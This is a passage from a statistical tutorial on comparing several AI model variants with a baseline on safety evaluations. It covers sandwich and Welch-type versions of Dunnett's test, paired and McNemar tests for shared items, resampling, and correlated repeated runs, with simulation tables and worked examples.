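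In the running example, with 50 scores per group and a noisy V5, HC3 and the plug-in procedure give practically the same results. With HC3, the standard error is 2.02 points for V1 and 4.52 for V5, and the shared critical value at 294 degrees of freedom is about 2.55. To be significant, V1's difference from the baseline has to reach 5.15 points, the same as in the plug-in procedure, and V5's has to reach 11.5 points instead of 11.6. With either method, V1 is significantly lower than the baseline and V5's difference is not significant.

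### What the missing degrees of freedom cost

With five scores per group, the choice between HC2 and HC3 matters a good deal. Suppose there are five variants and all groups are equally noisy. The sandwich test uses 24 degrees of freedom, which gives a critical value of 2.70. Each comparison really has only 8 degrees of freedom, for which the plug-in procedure uses 3.13, so HC2 is too lenient. HC3 also uses 2.70, but it overestimates the variance, which makes its standard error 12 percent larger. It therefore requires a difference of 3.02 Welch standard errors, which closes most of the gap between 2.70 and 3.13.

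However, this compensation depends only on group size, and a noisy variant needs more of it. If one variant has r = 3, its comparison with the baseline has 4.9 degrees of freedom, and the plug-in procedure requires a difference of about 3.7 standard errors, while HC3 still requires only about 3.0.

The next table gives approximate false-positive rates for single comparisons in this design, calculated from t distributions with the Welch-Satterthwaite degrees of freedom. Each rate should be a little over 1 percent.

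| Scores per group | Comparison | HC0 | HC2 | HC3 | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | quiet variants | 4.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 5 | noisy variant | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 10 | quiet variants | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 10 | noisy variant | 3.1% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 50 | quiet variants | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 50 | noisy variant | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Even HC0 with five scores has a lower false-positive rate on the noisy variant than the pooled test, whose rate is 8.6 percent at any sample size. The sandwich test's error also shrinks as the number of scores grows. But at n = 5, HC3's false-positive rate is still twice as high on the noisy variant as on the quiet ones, though this imbalance is smaller than the pooled test's.

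In 2002, Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey extended Welch's degrees-of-freedom correction to sandwich estimates in regression, and an R package documented on R-universe pairs their correction with HC2. The correction computes the degrees of freedom as if the variances were equal, so with equal groups it gives 2(n − 1), or 8 at n = 5, however noisy a variant is. This corrects the comparisons for the quiet variants but gives the noisy variant 8 degrees of freedom when it should have 4.9.

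### Error rates when all pairs are compared

The best-known simulation supporting the sandwich test is by Herberich and colleagues. They compared all six pairs of four groups, not several groups with a baseline, so their error rates do not carry over directly to Dunnett's test. The smallest design had groups of 12, 14, 16 and 18 scores, 60 in total, and the others had two, three and four times as many. The standard deviations were equal, rose from 3 to 9 as group size increased, or fell from 9 to 3. Two other settings used skewed scores. For each setting they plotted 41 estimates of the familywise error rate, each from 1,000 simulated datasets.

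| Setting | Pooled test for all pairs | Maximum-t test with HC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | close to 5% | close to 5% |
| Larger groups noisier | too strict at every size | close to 5% from 60 scores |
| Smaller groups noisier | far too lenient at every size | too lenient at 60 scores, close to 5% with more |

The degrees of freedom account for the difference between the last two rows. With 60 scores, the software assigns 56 degrees of freedom to every comparison. The comparison between the noisiest and quietest groups has only about 22 when the noisiest group is the largest, and about 13 when it is the smallest, because most of the uncertainty then comes from 12 scores. HC3 widens that smallest group's standard error by only 4 percent, too little to make up for the lower degrees of freedom.

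HC3 lost no power compared with the pooled test when the variances were equal, and it had more power when the larger groups were noisier. When the smaller groups were noisier, the pooled test detected more real differences, but only because its false positive rate was too high.

Herberich later repeated the simulation with milder differences in noise, from 1.25 to 2.75. When scores were skewed and the larger groups were noisier, HC3 needed 120 scores in total, or about 30 per group, to bring the error rate close to 5 percent. That was twice as many as with normally distributed scores. Safety scores are often skewed, so 120 is the better guide for them.

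### Error rates in comparisons with a baseline

Hasler compared HC3 with the plug-in procedure in simulations that Liu summarizes. The simulations covered several sets of comparisons, including Dunnett's, and used very small groups. The smallest group had as few as two scores, and each successive group had two more. When the smallest group was also the noisiest, HC3 gave far too many false positives. The plug-in procedure did so only when that group had two or three scores. HC3's error rate also rose with the number of groups, while the plug-in procedure's hardly changed. Hasler concluded that separate degrees of freedom are the more robust choice, especially when small samples have high variances.

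Adding groups makes HC3 worse because each one raises the shared degrees of freedom without adding information about the noisy group. A group with two scores gives a variance estimate with one degree of freedom, for which even an uncorrected t test needs a critical value of 12.7. HC3 enlarges the standard error of such a group by 41 percent, which is far too small an increase to compensate. Hasler also reanalysed a small dose-response study and found that HC3 could lead a toxicologist to classify a dangerous dose of 75 mg/kg as safe.

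Hothorn and Kluxen also included a sandwich test in their simulation of three doses and a control. The simulated groups, of about 10 each, are closer in size to those in a study that retrains each recipe several times. Each rate comes from 10,000 simulated datasets.

| Scores: control, highest dose | Variance factor of highest dose | Pooled | Pooled with reduced degrees of freedom | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
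| 10, 10 | 1 | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| 10, 10 | 4 | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| 20, 10 | 1 | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| 20, 10 | 4 | 6% | 3% | 6% |
| 5, 20 | 4 | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| 20, 10, skewed scores | 4 | 13% | 9% | 7% |

The sandwich test was too lenient in every row. Hothorn and Kluxen expected this because their version takes its critical value from large-sample theory. For three comparisons that value is 2.35, but with 10 equally noisy scores per group it should be about 2.56. Using 2.35 with an unbiased standard error raises the familywise error rate to roughly 8 percent, as in the first row. With only five control scores the rate reached 11 percent, because every comparison then depended on a variance estimated from five scores. HC3 with a t distribution would have done better, at least in the first row.

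As Hothorn and Kluxen describe it, the method in the column with reduced degrees of freedom keeps the pooled standard deviation and changes only the degrees of freedom and the correlations, so it is not a Welch-type test. That explains why it was never more lenient than the pooled test, and why it still had a 9 percent error rate with skewed scores. Its low rates are therefore not evidence for or against the plug-in procedure. The sandwich test's error rate fell from 8 to 6 percent as the noise grew, which is puzzling because a noisier group has fewer effective degrees of freedom. The pooled test's rate also fell unexpectedly, so the cause may lie in how the simulation generated its scores.

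Liu's simulations of three groups included Dunnett's test with all four versions from HC0 to HC3. The four versions differed little in one condition with 30 scores per group and mildly unequal variances. The second column gives the approximate difference that each test requires, in Welch standard errors.

| Version of Dunnett's test | Difference required | Power |
|---|---|---|
| HC0 | 2.21 | 80.9% |
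| HC1 | 2.25 | 80.0% |
| HC2 | 2.25 | 80.0% |
| Plug-in | 2.27 | 79.2% |
| HC3 | 2.29 | 78.9% |

The higher a test's threshold, the lower its power, and HC1 and HC2 tie because they are the same test when the groups are the same size. Liu concludes that HC3 has more power than the plug-in procedure with 30 or more scores per group, but in this condition HC3's reported power is slightly lower.

When the baseline had 10 scores and the variants had 30 and 50, Dunnett's test with HC0, HC1 or HC2 exceeded a 5 percent false-positive rate in several conditions, even with mild differences in noise. HC3 did better, but it also exceeded 5 percent when the small baseline was much noisier than the variants. Liu found that the plug-in procedure controlled its error rate in these designs. The sandwich tests were reliable too when the baseline had 50 scores and each variant had 30.

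Liu's check is also lenient. It allows each comparison an error rate of 5 percent, although with two comparisons and equal variances each should have a rate of about 2.7 percent. A version that passes can therefore still have too high a familywise error rate.

For HC2 and HC3, Liu recommends Tukey's test, which compares all pairs, instead of Dunnett's. This is probably because Tukey's larger critical value compensates for the missing degrees-of-freedom correction. With three groups, Tukey's test corrects for three comparisons rather than two, which raises the large-sample critical value by 6 percent, from 2.21 to 2.34. A developer who only needs comparisons with a baseline would do better to correct the degrees of freedom directly.

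### Which version to use at which group size

The relevant size is that of the smallest group, baseline included, counted in observations that match the claim.

With 50 or more scores in every group, HC2, HC3 and the plug-in procedure will almost always lead to the same conclusions, so the choice can be based on convenience. In R, the sandwich test needs only one extra argument to the standard function for Dunnett's test, and HC3 is the default version. The sandwich test also extends easily to models with other predictors, and related estimates can handle correlated scores. If the scores include rare catastrophic answers, 50 scores per group may be too few for any of these methods.

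With about 20 to 50 scores per group, the plug-in procedure and HC3 are both reasonable when groups have similar sizes. Liu's review of *The Dunnett procedure with possibly heterogeneous variances* reports that HC3 controlled the error rate well in its simulations with 20 scores per group, and lost less power than the plug-in procedure. If the smallest group is also the noisiest, the plug-in procedure is safer.

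With 5 to 20 scores per group, the plug-in procedure is the better default. HC3 is tolerable near 20 if the groups are the same size, but HC0 and HC1 have no advantage that justifies their error rates. Welch tests with Holm's correction are nearly as good as the plug-in procedure and easier to run. With fewer than five scores per group, the variance estimates are so poor that a significant result from any of these tests is weak evidence unless the difference is enormous. Training more seeds will help more than choosing another formula.

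### A variant with no failures

Sandwich and Welch-type tests can both be unreliable when failures are rare, even with large groups. If a variant passes every item, all its scores are equal, so every residual is zero and HC0, HC2, HC3 and Welch's formula all give an estimated variance of zero. The test is then calculated as if the variant's true failure rate were known to be exactly zero.

Good variants will often have no failures in a small sample. A model with a true failure rate of 0.8 percent, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in the cheating benchmark, would pass all of 50 independent items in 67 percent of evaluations.

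Suppose the baseline fails on 20 of 500 items, or 4 percent, and a new variant passes all 50 of its own separate items. The baseline's mean has a standard error of 0.88 percentage points, and the variant's has an estimated standard error of zero. The 4-point difference therefore gives t = 4.56, far beyond any critical value for five comparisons. HC3 gives the same t. But a variant with the same true failure rate as the baseline, 4 percent, would pass 50 items in a row with probability 0.96⁵⁰, or 13 percent, so the evaluation provides almost no evidence of an improvement.

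The error is so large because the baseline has ten times as many scores as the variant. Nearly all the real uncertainty therefore comes from the variant, whose estimated variance is zero. The error is much smaller when the groups are the same size. If the baseline fails on 7 of 50 items and the variant on none of 50, the Welch test gives p = 0.007, and Fisher's exact test, which uses the exact probabilities of the counts, gives p = 0.012.

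If several variants have no failures, their t statistics against the baseline are identical, with an estimated correlation of exactly 1, and software may fail to compute a critical value. If the baseline has no failures either, t is zero divided by zero.

Logistic regression, the standard model for pass-or-fail outcomes, does not solve this. If a variant has no failures, its estimate diverges to minus infinity and the standard error grows even faster, so the test result is not significant. Herberich mentions that earlier simulations found the maximum-t test too strict in some settings with binary data.

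Methods designed for counts work better. A developer can compare each variant with the baseline using Fisher's exact test, then apply Holm's correction to the p-values. In the example with 20 failures in 500 and none in 50, the two-sided p-value is 0.24 before correction. Fisher's test is somewhat too strict because counts are whole numbers, but it doesn't require estimating a variance.

A score test is less strict than the exact test. It computes the standard error by assuming that the two models fail equally often, here at a common rate of 20/550, or 3.6 percent. This gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, a t of 1.44 and a p-value of 0.15. The test does pool a variance, but only across the two groups being compared, which have the same variance if they fail equally often. The exact test is still safer here because fewer than two failures are expected in the variant's 50 items.

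For an interval, Alan Agresti and Brian Caffo's simple remedy adds one failure and one pass to each group before applying the usual formula. The counts become 21 of 502 and 1 of 52, and the estimated difference is −2.3 points with a standard error of 2.1. With a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons, the interval runs from −7.7 to 3.2 points. The unadjusted counts would give an interval from −6.3 to −1.7, which excludes zero.

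An exact interval for the variant's own failure rate also helps. After 50 passes and no failures, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is 7.1 percent, well above the baseline's observed 4 percent. If the variant's true failure rate were 4 percent, it would take 113 items for the chance of passing them all to fall below 1 percent.

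## When all variants answer the same items

The versions of Dunnett's test described so far treat the groups as independent, but most developers run the baseline and every variant on the same items. A hard item then lowers every model's score, so the groups are correlated. This correlation helps the developer because the shared difficulty cancels out in every comparison, but it also makes the standard test more vulnerable to a noisy variant.

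In the notation of Mandujano Reyes, subtracting the baseline's score on item i from variant v's score on the same item gives

(αᵥ − α₀) + (γᵢᵥ − γᵢ₀).

Here α is a model's effect and γ is its residual on the item. The item's difficulty δᵢ cancels in the difference. Let ψᵥ and ψ₀ be the residual variances of the variant and the baseline. If their residuals are independent, the mean difference over n items has variance (ψᵥ + ψ₀)/n.

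In the running example, a quiet group has a standard deviation of 10, so its variance is 100. Suppose item difficulty accounts for 60 of this and the residual for 40. With 50 shared items, the standard error of a quiet comparison is √(80/50) = 1.26 points, compared with 2.0 points when each model has its own 50 items. Reaching the smaller standard error with separate items would require 125 items per model.

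A difficulty share of 60 percent is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference roughly equals the standard error of one model's accuracy, which implies a share of about half. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, gave 79 models the same 80 prompts. The reliability coefficients they report for 58 of these models imply that prompts account for about 75 percent of the variance in scores and models for 0.4 percent. With a 75 percent share, using the same prompts for all models halves the standard error of a difference.

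### The repeated-measures version of the test

Statisticians call this design repeated measures, because it measures each item once under every model. The standard version of Dunnett's test for it works as follows:

1. Subtract the baseline's mean score from each variant's mean score.
2. From every score, subtract the mean of its model and the mean of its item, then add back the overall mean. What remains is the residual.
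3. Square the residuals, add them up over all models and items, and divide by k(n − 1), where k is the number of variants. This is the pooled residual variance s².
4. Divide each difference by s√(2/n) and compare it with Dunnett's ordinary critical value at k(n − 1) degrees of freedom.

With five quiet variants and 50 items, there are 245 degrees of freedom and the critical value is about 2.53. A difference of 3.2 points is then significant, whereas it would have to be 5.1 points if the variants answered separate items.

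The test is exact for normally distributed scores if the difference between any two models' scores has the same variance v, a condition called sphericity. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko prove that under sphericity the correlation between comparisons is 1/2. Let A and B be the first and second variants' scores, each minus the baseline's. Then A, B and A − B all have variance v. Since Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), we have v = 2v − 2Cov(A, B). The covariance is therefore v/2 and the correlation 1/2, however much the items vary in difficulty. The ordinary critical value applies because separate groups of equal size and variance also give a correlation of 1/2.

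Wang's data suggest that many capability benchmarks roughly meet this condition. On most of them, the noise in a paired comparison depended mainly on the models' accuracy and varied little between pairs with similar accuracy. Exceptions included two entries on a software benchmark that used a deterministic filter instead of drawing another answer from the model. All of Wang's data come from evaluations that score correctness, so they are weak evidence about graded safety scores. They also don't support expecting equal noise from a variant whose failure rate is far from the baseline's.

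### What one noisy variant does to the pooled residual

If the residual variances differ, s² estimates their average. On a single item, the squared deviations of the k + 1 models' residuals from their mean have an expected sum of k times the average residual variance. Over n items the total would be kn times that average, but subtracting each model's mean reduces it to k(n − 1) times, and s² divides by k(n − 1).

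Suppose V5 has a standard deviation of 30, so its variance is 900. Item difficulty still accounts for 60 of this, leaving a residual variance of 840. The pooled residual variance is then (5 × 40 + 840)/6 = 173. The test uses a variance of 2 × 173 = 347 for every item-level difference, but the correct value is 80 for a quiet variant and 880 for V5. The standard error is therefore √(347/80) = 2.08 times the correct value in the quiet comparisons and 0.63 times for V5.

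With separate items, these factors were 1.53 and 0.68. Sharing items makes the distortion worse because it removes the same 60 units of variance from every group, which is most of a quiet group's variance but very little of V5's. The ratio of their standard deviations therefore rises from 3 to √(840/40) = 4.6.

The table shows how the distortion grows with the share of a quiet group's variance that comes from item difficulty. It assumes five variants, one with a total standard deviation three times that of the other groups. The false-positive rates are for large samples, and the intended rate is 1.2 percent.

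| Share of quiet variance due to item difficulty | Quiet comparisons: standard error relative to correct value | Noisy comparison: standard error relative to correct value | Noisy comparison: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.53 | 0.68 | 8.6% |
| 30% | 1.70 | 0.66 | 9.9% |
| 60% | 2.08 | 0.63 | 11.5% |
| 80% | 2.77 | 0.60 | 12.9% |

At a share of 60 percent, the pooled test has a 4 percent chance of detecting a difference that a correct test would detect 84 percent of the time. When the variants answered separate items, that chance was 37 percent.

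Sharing items still helps, even for a developer who uses the pooled test. It lowers the difference that a quiet variant needs for significance from 7.7 points to 6.7. V5's noise removes most of the benefit, because without that noise the shared-item threshold would be about 3.3 points.

The exact factor depends on how much item difficulty affects V5's scores. The calculation assumes that a hard item lowers V5's score by as many points as it lowers the other models' scores. If difficulty affects V5 more than the other models, enough that its scores have the same correlation of 0.6 with every other model's, the factor for the quiet comparisons is 1.83 instead of 2.08.

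### Equal standard deviations are not enough

When variants answer separate items, a developer can check for unequal variances by comparing the groups' standard deviations. This check can miss a violation of the test's assumptions when all variants answer the same items, because the test then depends on the variances of the differences between variants' scores on each item.

The pooled test can produce too many false positives even when all six models have the same standard deviation. Suppose safety training has taught all five variants to refuse the same medical questions, which the baseline answers. The variants then resemble one another more than they resemble the baseline. For example, the item-level difference might have a variance of 80 between two variants and 160 between a variant and the baseline. The pooled test averages this variance over all 15 pairs of models, ten of which don't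 include the baseline. The average is 107, so every standard error is 0.82 times its correct value, and each comparison's false-positive rate rises from 1.2 to about 4 percent.

Pass-or-fail scores can violate the condition even when all failure rates are equal. Let b be the share of items that only the variant fails and c the share that only the baseline fails. Wang shows that the variance of the item-level difference is

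b + c − (b − c)².

Suppose the baseline, V2 and V3 each fail 24 of 400 items. V2 fails 20 of the baseline's 24 and four others, so b and c are both 1 percent and the standard error of its difference from the baseline is 0.7 percentage points. V3 fails 24 items that the baseline passes, so b and c are both 6 percent and the standard error is 1.7 points. If each model had answered separate items, the two comparisons would have had the same standard error.

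### A paired test for each comparison

The repair is to calculate each standard error from the differences themselves:

1. For each variant, subtract the baseline's score from the variant's score on every item. This gives n difference scores per variant.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the difference scores. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n.
3. Divide the mean by its standard error to get t, with n − 1 degrees of freedom.
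4. Compute the correlation, across items, between the difference scores of every two variants.
5. Find the critical value from the multivariate t distribution with these correlations and n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The first three steps are an ordinary paired t test. They don't require estimating item difficulty or any model's separate residual variance, and they remain correct when a variant's residuals are correlated with the baseline's.

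In the running example, the difference scores of two quiet variants correlate at 0.5, while those of V5 and a quiet variant correlate at 0.15. The critical value at 49 degrees of freedom is about 2.62.

| Variant | Difference | Pooled: standard error | Pooled: t | Paired: standard error | Paired: t | Paired: adjusted 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | −7 | 2.63 | −2.66 | 1.26 | −5.53 | −10.3 to −3.7 |
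| V2, V3, V4 | 0 | 2.63 | 0 | 1.26 | 0 | −3.3 to 3.3 |
| V5 | +10 | 2.63 | 3.80 | 4.20 | 2.38 | −1.0 to 21.0 |

In the pooled test, V1 and V5 are both significant at the critical value of 2.53, though V1 only barely. In the paired test, V1's loss is clearly significant, but V5's apparent improvement is not. If V1 had lost 5 points instead of 7, its pooled t would have been −1.90, too small to be significant, while its paired t would have been −3.95.

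The paired test loses little power at this sample size. If all six models were equally noisy, the critical value would be 2.53 for the pooled test, with 245 degrees of freedom, and 2.60 for the paired test, with 49. With only 10 items, the values would be further apart, at about 2.61 for the pooled test and 3.05 for the paired test.

Step 5 is an approximation, for the same reason as in the Welch-type tests. In 2013 Hasler simulated its effect, using 10,000 datasets per setting with three to six repeated measurements of the same subjects. For comparisons with a baseline, the procedure above was too lenient at almost every sample size, especially with few subjects and many groups. A version with fewer degrees of freedom did better, but it also became lenient as the number of groups grew.

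Hasler's third version used HC3 standard errors, which in this design are √(n/(n − 1)) times the ordinary paired ones. Its false positive rate was below the intended level in small samples but approached it as the number of subjects or groups increased. Unequal variances and the pattern of correlations had little effect on any of the three versions, which suggests that a noisy group does little harm when each comparison has its own standard error.

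In an evaluation with 50 items, HC3 widens the intervals by 1 percent, so the choice hardly matters. It matters more when a developer has written ten or fifteen scenarios and expanded each into many prompts, because each scenario then counts as one observation.

A Bonferroni correction avoids the approximation. For five comparisons at 49 degrees of freedom, its critical value is 2.68, only 2 percent above 2.62. Maxwell (1980), in *Pairwise Multiple Comparisons in Repeated Measures Designs*, tried five methods for comparing all pairs and also recommended Bonferroni with a separate error term for each comparison. In his simulations, Tukey's test with a pooled residual gave too many false positives when the equal-variance condition failed.

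For pass-or-fail scores, McNemar's test is the paired equivalent of a test for counts. It uses only the items on which the two models differ, and checks whether those items favour one model more than chance would explain. Suppose the baseline fails 7 of 50 items and a variant fails none. All seven differing items favour the variant, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.016. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.008. With five variants, the first step of Holm's correction requires a p-value of at most 0.01, which only the mid-p version meets.

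*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the mid-p version, based on simulations with 15 to 100 items. For the matching interval, it recommends a method by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price that adds one item to each of the two kinds of disagreement before applying the usual formula, so the estimated standard error isn't zero when a variant and the baseline agree on every item.

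### When the ordinary critical value still applies

Ivanchenko and Yamnenko calculated how the critical value changes when the equal-variance condition fails. They divide each difference by its own standard deviation, so the results apply to the paired test and do not justify pooling the residuals. The table gives large-sample values for five comparisons. The second column gives examples of safety evaluations where such patterns could arise.

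| Pattern | Possible example | Critical value |
|---|---|---|
| All pairwise differences equally variable | similar recipes trained from one baseline | 2.511 |
| Same correlation between all models, standard deviations from 1 to 2.25 | recipes that make behaviour increasingly erratic | 2.546 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, falling with distance | successive checkpoints of one training run | 2.429 |
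| Each item has its own steady trend across models | increasing strengths of one safety penalty | 2.339 |

In the last two rows, the correlations between comparisons are above 1/2, so the ordinary critical value is slightly too strict. Unequal standard deviations lower the correlations, which makes the ordinary value slightly too lenient. All the critical values are within about 7 percent of 2.511, so the standard errors still matter far more than the critical value when variants share items.

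If only the residual variances differ, as with V5, the correlations follow the formula from the Welch-type test for separate groups, with each group's residual variance in place of its total variance. Item difficulty does not affect these correlations.

Item difficulty cancels only when every model has a score on every item. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko show that when models have scores on different sets of items, difficulty no longer drops out of every comparison, and the correlations depend on how large difficulty is relative to the residual. Gaps are common in practice. Tang and colleagues, for example, could score 6,229 of the 6,320 responses they assigned. If a variant tends to time out on hard items, its mean over the remaining items will look too good. If a user would experience a timeout as a failure, the developer can score it as one, which keeps the item in the comparison. Otherwise,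 the developer should compare the two models only on the items both completed and report how many were excluded.

### Resampling whole items

Resampling can replace the multivariate t distribution. It treats the evaluation's items as a stand-in for the population they came from:

1. Compute the paired t statistic for each variant.
2. Draw n items at random with replacement, and keep the scores of all models on each item drawn.
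3. For each variant, compute the mean difference in this new sample, subtract the mean difference in the original data, and divide by the new sample's standard error.
4. Keep the largest of the k results, ignoring its sign.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The value that 5 percent of these maxima exceed is the critical value.

Drawing whole items preserves the correlations between models, including those due to shared item difficulty or a shared tendency to refuse certain questions. If the developer drew items separately for each model, item difficulty would no longer cancel in the differences between models, and the intervals would be too wide.

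Published evaluations already use parts of this procedure. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) draws 10,000 resamples, each with the same items for every model, and compares one model with a baseline, but does not correct for multiple comparisons. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compares a model's performance across languages, using the same items for every language in each of its 20,000 draws, and makes its intervals hold jointly.

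Resampling adds little to a single comparison, since Wang shows that resampling questions gives the same variance as the direct paired formula. Its advantage here is that it handles several correlated comparisons at once. It cannot be used to detect a kind of failure that doesn't appear in the original items.

Small samples are also a problem. Suppose a variant gives catastrophic answers on 3 of 50 items. About 4.5 percent of resamples will contain none of the three. In those resamples, the variant's mean is far from its original value and its standard error is much too small, so the t statistic is about 4. Because the critical value depends on the most extreme 5 percent of resamples, these few can determine it for every comparison, including those that involve less noisy variants.

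Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. In his simulations nearly all of them were too narrow, and for paired pass-or-fail scores none reached the intended coverage even at 100 items. He recommends the Šidák correction for joint intervals, which treats the comparisons as independent. Its large-sample critical value for five comparisons is 2.569, so ignoring the dependence widens the intervals only slightly here. He found that the Romano-Wolf method, a stepwise procedure like Holm's that takes its thresholds from resampling, performed well for p-values, but he recommends it only with at least 30 items.

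Rank-based tests are an option when the distances between scores mean little, as with a judge's five-point ratings. *Wild Bootstrapping Rank-Based Procedures* (2017) tested rank-based comparisons for repeated measures, including comparisons with a baseline. The usual approximation sometimes gave far too many false positives, most clearly when comparing groups with an overall average. The bootstrap version controlled the error rate much better.

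### Six models on 1,497 shared questions

Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six open models shows the benefit of modelling the items in real data. He tested whether the models differed at all, using an F statistic, which divides the variation between models by the error variance. F was 2.90 (p = 0.013) when he ignored which question each score belonged to, and 4.45 (p = 0.0005) when he included the questions. The two statistics have the same numerator, so their ratio shows that question difficulty accounted for about 35 percent of the error variance in the first analysis. This is well below the 60 percent in the running example, and the standard error of a difference fell by only about a fifth. Pairing scores by question did not change how many pairs of models differed significantly before correction.

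He also fitted a mixed model, a regression that treats items as a random sample. His first version included the 14 subject categories but not the individual questions, and gave a standard error of 1.57 percentage points for a difference, close to the unpaired value. Adding the questions lowered it to 1.30 points, compared with 1.28 from the paired tests. For one pair, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, the difference was significant after Bonferroni correction in the paired test but not in the mixed model, where the p-value was 0.0034 and the threshold was 0.0033.

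The mixed model and the paired tests agree closely, partly because the models being compared were about equally noisy. The mixed model assumes that they all have the same residual variance. Their accuracies ranged from 24 to 29 percent, so the variances of their scores differed by only about 14 percent. The study is good evidence for modelling the items, but it does not test what happens when one model is much noisier than the rest. With a variant like V5, the same mixed model would pool the residuals and distort every comparison.

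Common software can make this mistake without warning. According to its documentation, GraphPad Prism's repeated-measures analysis uses the pooled residual for every comparison if the user assumes sphericity. Otherwise, it runs a separate paired t test for each comparison, which is the right choice when one variant may be noisy. But when Prism fits a mixed model, it always assumes sphericity.

The Geisser-Greenhouse correction, a standard remedy for unequal variances in repeated measures, does not solve the problem either. Prism applies it only to the overall test of whether any groups differ. The University of Vermont's *Multiple Comparisons with Repeated Measures* explains that a correction factor calculated from all the data does not suit tests that use only some of the data. Here, the correction would adjust the comparison of V1 with the baseline for noise that comes from V5.

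## When the same items are run several times or models are retrained

The paired test uses one score per model and item. Many evaluations produce more, because developers run each item several times to average out randomness in the model's answers, and some also train each recipe with several seeds. Scores from the same item, or from the same trained model, tend to be similar. A test that treats them as independent underestimates the standard errors, by a different amount for each variant.

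### Ten runs of 100 items are not 1,000 scores

Statisticians call a set of correlated scores, such as the ten runs of one item, a cluster. Let every score have variance σ², and let two runs of the same item have a correlation of ρ. The sum of m runs then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs adds a covariance of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the item's mean. Dividing again by the number of items, N, gives the variance of the model's mean score:

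σ²/(Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first part is the variance that Nm independent scores would have, and the correlation inflates it by the factor in brackets. With pass-or-fail scores, ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between items. It is 0 if every item has the same failure rate and 1 if each item always passes or always fails.

Suppose a model fails 20 percent of the time on 100 items with ten runs each, and ρ is 0.7. The factor is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so the 1,000 responses contain as much information as 137 independent ones. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, but the correct value is 3.4. A single run of the 100 items would have given 4.0, so the nine further runs reduced the standard error by only about 15 percent. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 3.3, because repeated runs of an item can't provide more information than 1/ρ independent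 scores.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for some evaluations. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem, at a temperature of 0.3. The correlation between runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. Intervals that treated all 495 runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. In simulations based on three of the models, these nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 60 to 72 percent of the time.

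For a claim about only these 99 problems, the same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because differences between problems then don't count as noise. Pooling the runs therefore gives intervals of the wrong width for either claim.

Treating repeated runs as independent understates the standard error most when the runs are nearly identical. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, runs each model 30 times on each of 225 short scenarios at temperature 0, for a total of 6,750 runs per model. Counting those runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small (the square root of 30), so the benchmark uses one proportion per scenario.

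### Equal variances can become unequal

The inflation factor depends on ρ, which can differ between variants even when their single responses are equally variable. Suppose two variants both fail half the time, so a single response has a variance of 0.25 for each. The first variant's failures are mostly random from run to run, with ρ = 0.2. The second fails consistently on certain items, with ρ = 0.8. With ten runs per item, their inflation factors are 2.8 and 8.2. On 100 items, the standard errors of their mean scores are 2.6 and 4.5 percentage points, a difference that a developer would miss by comparing only the variances of single responses.

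The effect on Dunnett's test depends on how the developer handles the runs. Suppose the baseline and four variants have ρ = 0.2, the fifth variant has ρ = 0.8, and each model gets separate items. If the developer averages the runs of each item and pools the variances of those averages, the fifth variant's false-positive rate is about 4 percent instead of 1.2 percent. If the developer pools all responses as if they were independent, the false-positive rate is about 28 percent for the fifth variant and 13 percent for each of the others.

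The correlations that Zhou and colleagues measured differ less than this. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same variance per response, 0.245 and 0.250, but correlations of 0.88 and 0.65. Which of the two is noisier depends on whether the claim is about new problems or only these 99. With five runs, Claude Haiku's standard error was 11 percent larger than Gemini's for new problems, while Gemini's was about 70 percent larger for these 99.

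### Whether averaging the runs removes the problem

Averaging removes the noise from sampling responses but leaves the item-by-variant interaction, the tendency of some items to be harder for one variant in particular. In the running example with shared items, the residual variance is 40 for a quiet model and 840 for V5, a ratio of 21. Let the quiet models' 40 consist of 30 from interaction and 10 from sampling. V5's excess could come from either source:

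- If V5's variance is 40 from interaction and 800 from sampling, averaging 20 runs reduces it to 40 + 800/20 = 80. The quiet models' variance falls to 30.5, so the ratio drops to 2.6.
- If V5's variance is 830 from interaction and 10 from sampling, averaging 20 runs leaves it at 830.5, and the ratio rises to 27.

The table shows what the pooled repeated-measures test then does, for large samples.

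| Data | Ratio of residual variances | Quiet comparisons: standard error relative to correct value | V5: standard error relative to correct value | V5: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 21 | 2.08 | 0.63 | 11.5% |
| 20 runs, V5's excess from sampling | 2.6 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 3.5% |
| 20 runs, V5's excess from interaction | 27 | 2.32 | 0.62 | 12.1% |

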